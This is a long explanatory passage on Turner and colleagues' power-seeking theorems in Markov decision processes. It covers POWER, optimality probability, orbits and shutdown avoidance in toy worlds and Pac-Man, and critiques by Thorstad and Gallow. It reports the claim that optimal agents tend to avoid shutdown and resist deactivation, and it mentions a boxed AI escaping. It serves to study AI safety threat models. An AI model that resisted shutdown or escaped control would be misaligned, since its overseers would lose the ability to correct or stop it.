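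Every POWER value so far depends on the distribution over goals. Suppose the distribution contains only one goal, which gives a reward of 1 in shutdown and 0 everywhere else. Shutdown then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. The start state also has a POWER of 1, because the agent can shut down on its next step. All the other states have a POWER of 0, because the agent can't reach shutdown from any of them. Entering the right region would therefore reduce the agent's POWER from 1 to 0.

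At Turner's talk, an audience member, habryka, said that averaging over goals requires a choice of weights, and that power seems to appear only with particular choices. If the sample consisted of strange goals that favour being unable to do things, agents would care about shutting themselves off. Turner replied that in a system with finitely many states, one can use the maximum-entropy distribution, or at least assume that rewards are independent and have the same distribution in every state. He thought this would recover the normal notion of power without much information about which goals are reasonable.

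The reply works only once the modeller has decided what counts as a state, because the uniform distribution is neutral only between the states the modeller has listed. Suppose a robot can enter a storage room and switch itself off on any of ten shelves. If the modeller counts "off" as one state, a robot entering the room has a POWER of 1/2. If each shelf counts as a separate terminal state, the same robot has a POWER of 10/11 and is more powerful than an agent in the right region of the branching world. Giving the shelves independent rewards means assuming that the choice of shelf matters as much to the robot's goal as any other difference between states.

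Turner and his colleagues address power's dependence on the reward distribution by considering every way of reassigning the distribution's rewards to different states and checking which of two states has more power in most of them. Their theorems use this comparison instead of a uniform distribution, but still take the list of states as given.

For a given distribution, they say one action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. At γ = 0.9 and with uniform rewards, going right from the start seeks more POWER than going left, and going left seeks more than shutting down. The definition compares actions, so it doesn't sort them into those that seek power and those that don't. It also doesn't specify what optimal agents do. In the AXRP interview, Turner imagines someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one and could spend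 a step upgrading the teleporter to include it. The upgrade would slightly increase their power, but for most goals they would do better to skip it and go straight where they want to go.

### Comparison with empowerment

Empowerment is an earlier measure of an agent's influence that needs no distribution over goals. Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani define it as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so empowerment is high if the agent's choices make a large and reliable difference to what it will see. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct observations the agent can bring about in n steps. If the agent can see which state it is in, two reachable states give 1 bit and four give 2 bits.

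Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose n arbitrarily, whereas γ already expresses how much the future matters to the agent. Their first counterexample is a state whose empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, such as a hub with two neighbours that each lead only back to it. After an odd number of steps the agent could be in either neighbour, which gives 1 bit, but after an even number it must be back at the hub, which gives 0 bits. Empowerment therefore has no limit as n grows. The hub's POWER varies smoothly with γ and has the same formula as L-down's.

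Their other counterexample concerns control over the whole path. In two worlds, the agent passes through a black state and later reaches a red one. In the first world, its choice of black state restricts which red states it can reach, while in the second it can choose the two independently. The second agent has more control, since it can get both the best black state and the best red state. Yet empowerment is the same in both worlds for every n, because it counts the states the agent can reach at one moment, not which states it can combine in a single path. In the simplest version, with two black states followed by two permanent red ones, POWER at γ = 0.5 is about 0.617 in the first world and 0.667 in the second.

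The same problem arises in the branching world. An agent in either L-down or R-down can be in either of two states after any number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit for every n, even though only the agent in R-down can stay wherever it prefers.

Turner and his co-authors concede that empowerment can be adjusted, perhaps by measuring the agent's influence over the entire sequence of states that a fixed policy produces. This would distinguish the regions, since such policies produce three different paths from R-down and two from L-down. The counterexamples therefore apply to the standard definition of empowerment, not to the general idea of measuring influence without reference to goals.

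A difference would remain after the adjustment. One of the three paths from R-down alternates forever between the two states, which is never the uniquely best plan for any goal. If the agent couldn't return from R-up to R-down, R-down would have two paths instead of three, but its POWER would still be 2/3. Options that don't help with any goal don't add to POWER. Someone who wants to avoid assumptions about goals may still prefer empowerment, though a count of reachable states depends just as much on the modeller's list of states.

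Turner conjectures a lower bound on POWER in terms of empowerment, for deterministic worlds that contain a state the agent can't leave. The reasoning is that an agent that can reach many states at step t can at least choose the best of them for that step. For L-down at γ = 0.9, the bound with n = 1 is about 0.517, and the actual POWER is 0.588. A proof would have to account for how choosing the best state now can force the agent into worse ones later.

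### Agents that can't find the best plan

A definition of power based on optimal value seems to imply that you have the power to win the lottery, because optimal value assumes that an agent always makes the best choice, and some ticket you could buy would win. Turner and colleagues accept that this is wrong for people and other agents that can't compute optimal policies.

In his talk, Turner gives the example of facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot you. Human brains aren't secure systems, so he suspects that some bizarre series of twitches would incapacitate everyone watching. Every optimal policy might begin with those twitches, and your average optimal value would still be high. But you have no way to discover them, so intuitively you have almost no power. Turner instead asks how well *you* could achieve many goals, given how you actually choose what to do.

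The formal version adds a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows for that goal. The bounded agent's POWER is its average reward per step from the next step onwards when it follows that policy. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

The power paper applies this to a world with 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. From the starting state, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to terminal state 1 and the other half to terminal state 2. On the right, one action leads to state 3, one leads to state 4, and all the rest lead to state 5. An agent that tries actions at random will soon learn how to reach states 1, 2 and 5, but it almost certainly won't find states 3 and 4 in any reasonable time.

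The agent's POWER at the start depends on how much it has learned. The values below are for γ = 1 and uniform rewards.

| What the agent knows | Outcomes it can choose between | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | none | 1/2 |
| How to reach states 1, 2 and 5 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Everything | 5 | 5/6 |

The agent becomes more powerful by learning, even though it hasn't moved and its environment hasn't changed. Its knowledge also affects which direction gives it more POWER. Ordinary POWER is higher on the right, where three terminal states give a value of 3/4, than on the left, where two give 2/3. An agent with the middle level of knowledge can find only one of the states on the right, so going right gives it 1/2 and it should go left. An observer who assumed this agent had perfect knowledge would predict the wrong direction.

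It is hard to specify pol for a real agent. Ben Pace, in the audience at the talk, said that he had no good sense of how to define which solutions a human can find, and that the same problem arises for AI systems. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's data or search time, but admitted that he didn't have clean answers. Daniel Filan, who later interviewed him on the podcast, raised a different problem. A trained game-playing agent has no obvious place to insert a new goal, so it isn't clear what its policy for that goal would be. Turner agreed that this would matter to anyone who wanted to implement the measure, and defended it for the time being as a conceptual tool. Without a way to specify pol, the bounded version explains why the lottery verdict is wrong, but it can't be used to calculate the power of any actual person or machine.

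Rob Miles asked how an agent's power could ever change over time, since an AI in a box that has thought of a good escape plan seems to already have the power it would have outside. For ordinary POWER at γ = 1, a result in Turner's dissertation implies that it does. If an agent can get from one state to another with certainty, its POWER is never higher in the second state than in the first. When γ is lower, an agent that can certainly escape may still gain POWER by doing so, because its choices are then closer. The bounded version of POWER allows a much larger gain. If the AI doesn't know how to escape and somebody unexpectedly opens the box, it can then achieve goals for which it previously had no workable plan.

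## Why keeping options open is optimal for most goals

POWER measures how useful a position is on average, but an observer usually wants to know what the agent will do next. Turner and colleagues therefore define the optimality probability of action a in state s, written P(s, a, γ), as the probability that at least one optimal policy for R takes a in s, where R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution. A goal can have several optimal actions, so the probabilities for all the actions in a state may add up to more than 1.

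*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of an earlier version of the theory, uses a game in which the agent can eat candy or wait. If it waits, it can then eat chocolate or hug a friend. Candy, chocolate and hug are terminal states, and every state has an independent, uniformly random reward. When γ is close to 0, only the next state matters, so eating candy and waiting each have an optimality probability of 1/2. When γ is close to 1, only the terminal state matters. Each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent must wait to reach two of them, so waiting has an optimality probability of 2/3.

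The start of the branching world behaves in a similar way under uniform rewards:

| Action at the start | Optimality probability, γ = 0 | Optimality probability, γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| shut down | 0.333 | 0.235 |
| go left | 0.333 | 0.294 |
| go right | 0.333 | 0.471 |

The difference can be much larger. In the same post's tic-tac-toe example, the opponent plays a fixed strategy, and a goal is any assignment of rewards to boards, whether or not it rewards winning. All but one of the agent's moves end the game, and the remaining move lets it choose between five final boards. For a farsighted agent, that move has a 50 per cent probability of being optimal, compared with 10 per cent for each of the others.

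All these numbers depend on the distribution. If the observer knows that the goal rewards only L-entry, going left has an optimality probability of 1 and going right has 0, and the reverse holds if the goal rewards only R-entry. Earlier versions of the theorems avoided this dependence by requiring rewards to be independent and to have the same distribution in every state. The later version drops this requirement and compares each goal with every goal that rearranges its rewards among the states.

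### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

A permutation φ of the states rearranges a goal's rewards. The permuted goal, written φ·R, gives state φ(s) the reward that R gave to s. The orbit of R is the set of all the different goals that these permutations produce. The branching world has eight states, so it has 40,320 permutations. A goal with eight different rewards has 40,320 members in its orbit, but a goal that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest has only eight, because many permutations just swap equal rewards.

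One can permute a distribution over goals in the same way. If rewards are independent and every state has the same reward distribution, permuting the states doesn't change the distribution over goals, so its orbit has one member.

Turner and colleagues compare two quantities, f and g, by letting the members of each orbit vote on which is larger. They write f ≥most g if, for every R,

number of R′ in the orbit of R with f(R′) > g(R′) ≥ number of R′ in the orbit of R with f(R′) < g(R′)

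The same definition applies to orbits of distributions. It doesn't count members for which f and g are equal. If f is greater for three members and g is greater for three, f ≥most g still holds, so "most" can mean exactly half of the members that count. Each theorem therefore has an additional condition under which g ≥most f is false, which guarantees that f is greater for a strict majority of the counted members in at least one orbit.

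In the orbit of single-state goals, left and right draw three-all. The next simplest orbit contains the 28 goals that give 1 to two states and 0 to the other six. At γ = 0.9, they vote as follows:

| Optimal action at the start | Number of goals |
|---|---|
| right only | 10 |
| left only | 8 |
| left and right equally | 3 |
| shutdown only | 7 |

Going right is optimal for ten goals and going left for eight. Shutting down is optimal for all seven goals that reward shutdown, since the agent then receives 1 at every later step.

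The informal post describes a hypothetical sceptic who presents a reward function for which entering an undesirable state is optimal, and concludes that instrumental convergence is subjective. The theorems allow for such goals, because they count each one alongside its rearrangements. But they give every rearrangement the same weight, which is one reason critics such as Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, question how much the theorems imply about real AI systems.

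### Copies and the matching argument

The theorems compare sets of options by looking for a copy of one inside the other. At γ = 0.9, an agent in L-down or R-down has these visit distributions:

| Starting state and plan | Visits to the lower state | Visits to the upper state |
|---|---|---|
| L-down, stay | 10 | 0 |
| L-down, alternate | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| R-down, stay | 10 | 0 |
| R-down, alternate | 5.26 | 4.74 |
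| R-down, go up and stay | 1 | 9 |

Swapping L-down with R-down and L-up with R-up turns both plans from L-down into plans from R-down. More generally, a set B contains a copy of a set A if some permutation of the states turns every member of A into a member of B. The permutation can only swap states in pairs or leave them in place, so applying it twice restores the original arrangement.

If we also swap L-entry with R-entry, the copy extends to the whole of both regions. From the start, the agent has four visit distributions that go left and six that go right, and the swap maps the four left ones to four of the right ones.

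This is enough to show that, in any orbit, going left can't be optimal for more goals than going right. Let R be a goal for which going left is optimal and going right isn't, and let R′ be R after the swap.

1. Going right under R′ is worth at least as much as going left under R, because the agent can follow the mirror image of its best plan on the left.
2. Going left under R′ is worth no more than going right under R, because every plan on the left has a mirror image on the right.
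3. Left was worth more than right under R, so right is worth more than left under R′.
4. The swap doesn't change the reward for shutdown. Since left was at least as good as shutting down under R, right is at least as good under R′.

Going right is therefore optimal for R′ and going left isn't. Two different goals can't have the same partner, because repeating the swap recovers the original goal. So each orbit contains at least as many goals that favour right as favour left.

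In the orbit of 28 goals, left is better for eight. The swap pairs each of these with a goal for which right is better, and right is also better for two other goals. The first rewards L-up and R-up. The swap leaves it unchanged, and right is better because the agent can stay in R-up but not in L-up. The second rewards L-up and R-down. The swap turns it into the goal that rewards R-up and L-down, for which the two directions are equally good.

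### Results that hold at every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 applies the matching argument to POWER. Write F_nd(s) for the non-dominated options at s, meaning the visit distributions that are uniquely best for some goal at some discount rate. Suppose that F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′). Then, for every γ from 0 to 1 and all distributions over goals with bounded rewards,

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ)

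If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy of F_nd(s′), the reverse is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. R-down meets both conditions relative to L-down because an agent at R-down can also move to R-up and stay there. Both states also rank above shutdown, which has only one option.

These comparisons hold only for two states at a time. The distributions under which L-down has more POWER than shutdown needn't be the ones under which R-down has more than L-down. For example, take the eight distributions that each contain one single-state goal. L-down has more POWER than shutdown under two of them and less under one, while R-down has more than L-down under two and less under two. But the three states are not in strict order under any of the eight.

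Proposition 6.9 is about actions. Let F(s | a) be the visit distributions available at s if the agent takes action a there, and suppose that F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′). Turner and colleagues draw two conclusions for every γ from 0 to 1, each with its own condition:

- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then the average POWER of the next state after a ≥most the average POWER of the next state after a′.
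- If the states that a and a′ lead to are accessible from s only through those two actions (or exact duplicates of them), then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

The reverse statements are false for γ strictly between 0 and 1 if a also offers an option that is outside the copy and uniquely best for some goal. In the branching world, going right meets all of these conditions when compared with going left, and the extra option is to go straight to R-up and stay there.

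The matching works only if the condition on access holds. If a third action from the start also led to R-up, swapping the rewards of L-up and R-up would change that action's value too, and the action might become better than going right.

For example, most optimal policies shouldn't immediately break something they could break later. But the copy requirement is so strict that the proposition doesn't cover the choice between going right and shutting down. An agent that shuts down reaches its permanent state in one step, and no plan on the right does this because the agent must first pass through R-entry.

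Consider the 28 goals that give 0 to two states and 1 to the other six. At every γ strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown is better than going right for seven of these goals and worse for six. In six of the seven where shutdown is better, R-entry has a reward of 0, so an agent that goes right loses one step's reward even if it receives 1 at every later step. To show that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, Turner and colleagues consider agents that disregard such temporary losses.

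### Where farsighted agents end up

An average-optimal policy maximises the average reward per step over an infinite future. A policy affects this average only through the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state, called a recurrent state distribution. Rewards that the agent collects only before it settles into its long-run behaviour don't affect the average.

From the start of the branching world, the agent has six such long-run outcomes. It can stay in shutdown, L-down, R-up or R-down, or it can split its time equally between L-up and L-down or between R-up and R-down. Splitting its time between R-up and R-down is never uniquely best.

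Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run outcomes available from the same state, D and D′. Write P(D, average) for the probability that some average-optimal policy leads to an outcome in D. The theorem has two conditions. D must contain a copy of D′, and no outcome in either set may share a state with a non-dominated outcome outside them. Then

P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average)

If D has a non-dominated outcome outside its copy of D′, the reverse is false. In the branching world, let D be the outcomes on the right and D′ those on the left. Shutdown, the only other outcome, shares no state with either region, so average-optimal agents tend to end up on the right.

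The ban on shared states is needed even for comparisons that look trivial. Staying in L-down and staying in shutdown are copies of each other, since each means remaining in one state forever. But under uniform rewards, staying in shutdown is best with probability 0.235 and staying in L-down with probability only 0.2. If L-up has a higher reward than L-down, the agent does better by alternating between the two than by staying in L-down. No alternative to staying in shutdown shares its reward in this way.

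Corollary 6.14 is the result that the paper applies to shutdown. It concerns any state x where the agent can remain forever. If the agent can also reach at least one other state of this kind, then

P(all long-run outcomes except staying in x, average) ≥most P(staying in x, average)

If there are at least three states in total where the agent could stay, the reverse is false. One can prove the inequality by swapping x with another of these states. The comparison covers every long-run outcome, so no other outcome could violate the condition about shared states.

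Comparing average rewards changes the vote on the 28 goals with two zeros. Going right now beats shutting down by seven votes to one, because a zero in R-entry no longer counts. The earlier result depended on ties. Under many of these goals, the agent can receive a reward of 1 forever by several routes, so a single reward along the way decided which route was best. If an orbit has no ties in average reward, the vote at discount rates close enough to 1 matches the average-reward vote.

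### Shutdown and Pac-Man

The corollary applies equally to shutdown, to staying in R-up, and to a robot idling forever at one particular spot in the middle of a room. In each case, the alternatives include at least one state that is just as good a candidate for having the highest reward.

An agent can't leave shutdown, whereas a robot may pass through the middle of the room, or even pause there, on its way to somewhere it prefers. If shutdown is a terminal state, an agent that ends up anywhere else must have avoided it entirely. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments, and that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they physically could.

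The argument also applies to Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze while avoiding ghosts. The rules of the game stay the same, but its score is discarded, so a goal can assign any reward to any game screen. In the paper's example, a ghost is to Pac-Man's left, so going left kills him at once and leads to a terminal "game over" screen. The other directions give access to thousands of long-run outcomes that he can't reach by going left. Most reward functions therefore make it average-optimal not to go left, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

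This doesn't mean that most goals favour staying alive as long as possible. In the power paper's version, the terminal screen shows the final arrangement of the maze, so dying later can produce a different screen. An agent might avoid the nearby ghost because its favourite screen shows a later death. If every death led to the same blank screen, the corollary would imply that average-optimal agents tend to avoid dying altogether.

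### More copies, larger majorities

A guaranteed majority of at least half is weak when one action leads to a single outcome and another leads to thousands. The power paper left open whether more symmetries guarantee a larger majority, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that they do.

"Power and the attainable utility landscape" illustrates the idea with a simplified Pac-Man game that has three final outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. The six ways of assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes form one orbit.

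| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

If a goal makes death the best outcome, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's produces two different goals that favour survival. The two goals that favour death therefore correspond to four that favour survival, so survival is best for two-thirds of the orbit.

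Suppose that a set B contains n copies of a set A, and that swapping A with any one copy leaves the other copies unchanged. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many goals favor B as favor A, so B does at least as well as A for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit.

Appendix D applies this to the branching world, where the agent can stay forever in shutdown or in any of three other states. For any goal that makes shutdown the only average-optimal outcome, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for each of the other three states in turn produces three goals that favour avoiding it. Avoiding shutdown is therefore average-optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit. Under uniformly distributed rewards, the share is about 76.5 per cent. Shutdown has the highest reward of the four states for a quarter of goals, but for some of these the agent does even better by alternating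 between L-up and L-down.

The same reasoning applies to places that share a layout. Suppose a robot must choose between a one-way door to a single room and another to two rooms, each with the same long-run possibilities as the first. The pair contains two copies of the single room, so choosing it is average-optimal for at least two-thirds of every orbit. In Pac-Man the number of copies may be enormous, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death average-optimal.

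Turner's summary of the result in his dissertation is that a greater proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. But the bound depends on the number of copies, which can grow much faster than POWER. Going from ten terminal options to a hundred adds little POWER under uniform rewards, but a single competing terminal state is then best for only 1 in 101 goals, down from 1 in 11.

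The theorem counts only whole copies of the smaller set. If one door leads to two terminal states and another leads to three, the larger set contains one whole copy, so the guaranteed ratio is still one to one. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that a ratio of three to two is provable in such cases.

### When gaining POWER is a detour

It may seem that these results are true by definition, since an agent with more options can do better for more goals. Turner and colleagues refute this in Appendix B with a world in which going north leads to more POWER than going northeast, but is optimal for fewer goals. At γ = 1 and with uniform rewards, their figures are:

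| Action | POWER of the next state | Optimality probability |
|---|---|---|
| north | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| northeast | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A five-state world is enough to produce these numbers. From the start, the agent can go north to an inn or northeast to a junction. At the inn, it can stay forever or continue to the junction. At the junction, it can't go back to the inn and must choose between two terminal states, A and B.

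An agent at the inn can still settle in any of three places, so its POWER at γ = 1 is 3/4. An agent at the junction can settle in only two, so its POWER is 2/3. But going north to the inn is optimal for only a third of goals, because the inn must have the highest reward and each of the three places is equally likely to have it. If A or B has the highest reward, going straight to the junction is better, since stopping at the inn spends a step on a lower reward.

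POWER depends on how much better one choice is than another, while optimality probability depends only on which choice is better. At γ = 0.9, a goal that gives a reward of 1 only in A is worth 8.1 if the agent goes northeast and 7.29 if it goes north. A goal that rewards only the inn is worth 9 if the agent goes north and 0 if it goes northeast. Going north therefore yields slightly less for two of the three destinations and much more for the third, so it has a higher average value even though going northeast is more likely to be optimal.

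Changing the distribution doesn't make the claim true. At γ = 1, the inn has at least as much POWER as the junction for most distributions, in the formal sense of "most", because its long-run outcomes include all of the junction's. If going north were also optimal for most goals, it would have to be at least as likely to be optimal as the alternative under uniform rewards, because the uniform distribution's orbit has only one member. But under uniform rewards, going north is optimal with probability 1/3 and the alternative with probability 2/3.

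Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply here because the agent needs an extra step to reach A or B if it goes north, so the northern plans don't contain a copy of the northeastern ones. Theorem 6.13 applies to the long-run outcomes, but it predicts only where average-optimal agents tend to end up, not which route they take.

The two measures agree more reliably at a fork, where each action leads to a separate set of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set tends to be average-optimal and to seek more POWER. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common in environments with irreversible actions. Applying the theorems therefore requires knowing how the agent's routes connect, as well as how many options each next state offers.

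### What the theorems assume

The environment must have a finite number of states and actions, and the agent must always know which state it is in. Many real tasks don't meet the second requirement. A robot may not know what is behind a door, so its best action depends on its beliefs as well as the actual state. The counting argument in Turner and Tadepalli's paper doesn't itself require a finite environment, but they don't see how to apply it to partially observed environments with infinitely many states.

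The copies must also be exact. Suppose going right in the branching world has a 1 per cent chance of sending the agent to shutdown instead. The right region is still better than the left for an agent that gets there, but Proposition 6.9 no longer applies, because no permutation can turn guaranteed arrival on the left into a 99 per cent chance of arriving on the right.

This small risk can change whether left or right is better for more goals. Among the 28 goals that give a reward of 1 to two states, there were three for which left and right had been equally good at γ = 0.9. The risk makes left better for all three, so left is now the better choice for eleven goals, against ten for right. A risk this small can only reverse close calls, and many goals have no ties for it to break. But the example shows why one can't assume that the theorem still holds when the symmetry is only approximate.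 Turner and colleagues list "almost similar" sets of long-run outcomes as a problem for future work.

The discount rate γ limits the results about shutdown. Strict comparisons of POWER at γ = 1 also hold when γ is close to 1, but Turner and colleagues don't prove the same for optimality probability. The goals with two zeros show that ties can reverse a majority at every γ below 1.

The four results concern optimal policies, but learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting argument to several other ways of making decisions. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but caution that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

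## Whether counting goals predicts what a particular agent will do

An observer who wants to use these theorems to predict an agent's behaviour has to reason roughly as follows:

1. An action is optimal for most rearrangements of a goal.
2. This agent's goal is like a random draw from those rearrangements.
3. Therefore, the agent will probably take that action.

The theorems establish the first premise for environments with the right symmetries. The second premise concerns where the agent's goal came from, so no theorem about the environment can establish it.

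The second premise requires only that the observer has no reason to favour one member of an orbit over another, not that every conceivable goal is equally likely. For example, the premise holds for an observer who is certain that an agent wants to be in exactly one of the eight states of the branching world but has no idea which one.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. They think that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions. But they add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. In the extreme case, an observer who knows the goal exactly can work out the optimal action directly and doesn't need to count goals, though the theorems still apply to that goal's orbit.

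The larger the majority, the more prior information it takes to overturn the prediction. Suppose the goals that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber the others by exactly three to one, the minimum for a farsighted agent in the branching world. If each goal that favours shutdown is twice as likely as each goal that doesn't, the agent has only a 40 per cent chance of shutting down. If each is ten times as likely, the chance is 77 per cent. In Pac-Man, where perhaps one goal in a million favours immediate death, a factor of ten would hardly matter. With a large majority, the prediction therefore withstands modest errors about which goals are likely, but it can still fail if a few members of an orbit have nearly all the probability.

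### Goals the agent could have had

Thorstad gives an example of an agent in the branching world with the following values:

| State | Value |
|---|---|
| shutdown | 3 |
| start, L-entry, R-entry | 0 |
| L-up, L-down | 2 |
| R-up, R-down | 1 |

This agent shuts itself down at every discount rate. At γ = 0.9, shutting down is worth 27, going left 16.2 and going right 8.1. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of one of the two upper or lower states on the right, the agent goes right instead. If we swap it with the value of L-up or L-down, the agent goes left.

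These eight values have 1,680 distinct arrangements. For an agent that maximises average reward, avoiding shutdown is strictly better in 1,210 of them, shutting down is strictly better in 321, and the rest are ties. But the agent in the example has one particular arrangement, and it shuts down. Thorstad calls facts about the other arrangements "motivationally inert" because an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them.

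He considers that the count might still matter if the agent wants shutdown only by luck, meaning that a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of the other arrangements. In that case, developers who trained many such agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad doubts that counting goals predicts what a particular agent will do, because of how the reasoning would apply to people. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. He might have had these values swapped if his parents, genes and upbringing had been different, but he doesn't think this could easily have happened. Suppose he can also blackmail her, at −150, or murder her, at −500. Helping is the best option in only 6 of the 24 arrangements of these four values, but adding more crimes to the list hasn't made him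 more likely to commit one. He expects something similar of a superintelligent agent with an imperfect capacity for moral learning and imperfect training data. It could reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, however many ways there are to disempower humanity.

The old lady example is a good argument against treating the size of an orbit as a probability. But Thorstad's confidence about himself comes from knowing a lot about how people acquire their values, and an observer may know much less about an AI system. Thorstad says that his opponents' claim is hard to assess in this model because it doesn't represent learning or training.

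He also interprets the alternatives to shutdown as grievous harms to humanity, which makes them sound worse than they need to be. An agent can avoid shutdown without having a goal of causing harm. If a robot's goal is to deliver boxes, and being switched off does nothing for that goal, then it's optimal for the robot to stay on. Ordinary training could lead a robot to value deliveries above shutdown, whereas a person would need a strange upbringing to value robbery above kindness. Counting goals doesn't tell us whether the robot would do anything terrible to stay on, either.

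### Dreamland

In his other argument, Thorstad uses the theorems to reach a conclusion that their defenders may not want. He replaces the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the other regions. In the branching world, three states are enough, provided the agent can also stay in each of them. One corresponds to R-entry and the other two to R-up and R-down. The theorem that implies a preference for right over left then also implies a preference for Dreamland over both, at every discount rate.

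The table shows how often a farsighted agent would do best to end up in Dreamland if every state had an independent, uniformly random reward. The majority grows as Dreamland gets bigger.

| Number of states in Dreamland | Share of goals for which Dreamland is best |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 24% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 97% |

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the argument with two unattractive options. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, but then designers can easily remove the danger by giving every agent a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but he thinks it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. If an agent would treat a hundred sheep-counting states much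 like a single shutdown state, we can't infer much from shutdown being a single state in a diagram.

The first option is hard to believe. The box-delivering robot gets nothing from Dreamland, no matter how many states the designers add. Dreamland dominates the count only because most rearrangements of a goal put some of its highest rewards there. Anyone who wouldn't rely on Dreamland as a safety measure already doesn't treat real goals as random draws from these orbits.

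Defenders can take the second option and keep the theorems by pointing out that the list of states is a substantive assumption, as it was for the storage room with ten shelves. A modeller who lists a hundred sheep-counting states and gives every rearrangement equal weight assumes that the agent may care as much about which sheep it counts as about anything in the outside world. If every state in Dreamland must have the same reward, Dreamland is equivalent to ordinary shutdown and its share falls from 97 per cent back to 24 per cent. The theorem is correct for both lists, so the modeller has to decide which is realistic.

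However, the states outside shutdown need the same scrutiny. Staying alive in Pac-Man gives access to thousands of long-run outcomes, but many of the screens are nearly identical. If a goal assigns them the same reward, they shouldn't count as separate reasons to stay alive. In the branching world, suppose every state in the two regions must have the same reward, called the reward for "running". Then there is one reward for running and one for shutdown, and the long-run majority against shutdown disappears.

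A defender of the prediction needs a reason to think that goals distinguish more finely between outcomes in the outside world than between ways of being switched off. That seems plausible for many systems, since people usually build them to do things in the outside world. But an observer has to know this about people and the systems they build before drawing the diagram. Thorstad likewise concludes that claims about most goals can predict an agent's behaviour only with assumptions about its learning capacities and training environment.

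### Even odds between any two acts

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that goals are random and examines how much follows for a superintelligent agent that chooses by expected utility. He represents the agent's desires by assigning a number to each way the world could turn out, which he calls a "world". The agent values an act by averaging these numbers, weighted by how probable each world would be if it performed the act.

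Gallow counts desires as randomly sampled if they meet three conditions:

- The observer expects the agent to value every world equally on average.
- For each world, a value some distance above that average is as likely as a value the same distance below it.
- Learning how much the agent values some worlds reveals nothing about how much it values the others.

He proves that in any one-off decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer act A to act B as B to A, whatever the acts are. One way to see this is to reflect every value about the average, so that a world valued 3 above the average becomes one valued 3 below it. The reflection reverses the agent's preference between A and B, and under the three conditions the reflected desires are as likely as the original ones.

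If the choice is between acquiring resources and not acquiring them, each option is equally likely to be the best. With three or more acts, some may be more likely than others to be the best, but none can have more than a 50 per cent chance. The best act has to be better than every alternative, and any act has only a 50 per cent chance of being better than any particular one.

Gallow distinguishes "small worlds", which can come about through more than one act, from "grand worlds", whose descriptions determine which act the agent chose. He notes that many formal treatments of instrumental convergence, including the one by Turner and colleagues, start with small worlds. But an agent may care how it gets to an outcome. An agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi may not want to take a break to repurpose the atoms of humanity, even if that would help it calculate more digits later. Gallow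 therefore thinks grand worlds are the right model for arguments about catastrophe. The even odds between two acts hold for both kinds of world.

### Three biases

Gallow nonetheless finds three ways that random desires make some choices more likely than others. One is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act that could lead to many possible worlds has an expected utility close to the average, because good and bad worlds tend to cancel out. An act with a certain outcome is more likely to be very good or very bad, so it is more often the best of several acts, though also more often the worst.

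If the values are normally distributed, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin flip between two worlds and 0.5 for an equal chance of four worlds. In a grand-world decision between these three acts, their chances of being best are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent respectively. Gallow uses the same percentages to illustrate that the bias is modest. He also proves that each act in a grand-world decision between n acts has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts.

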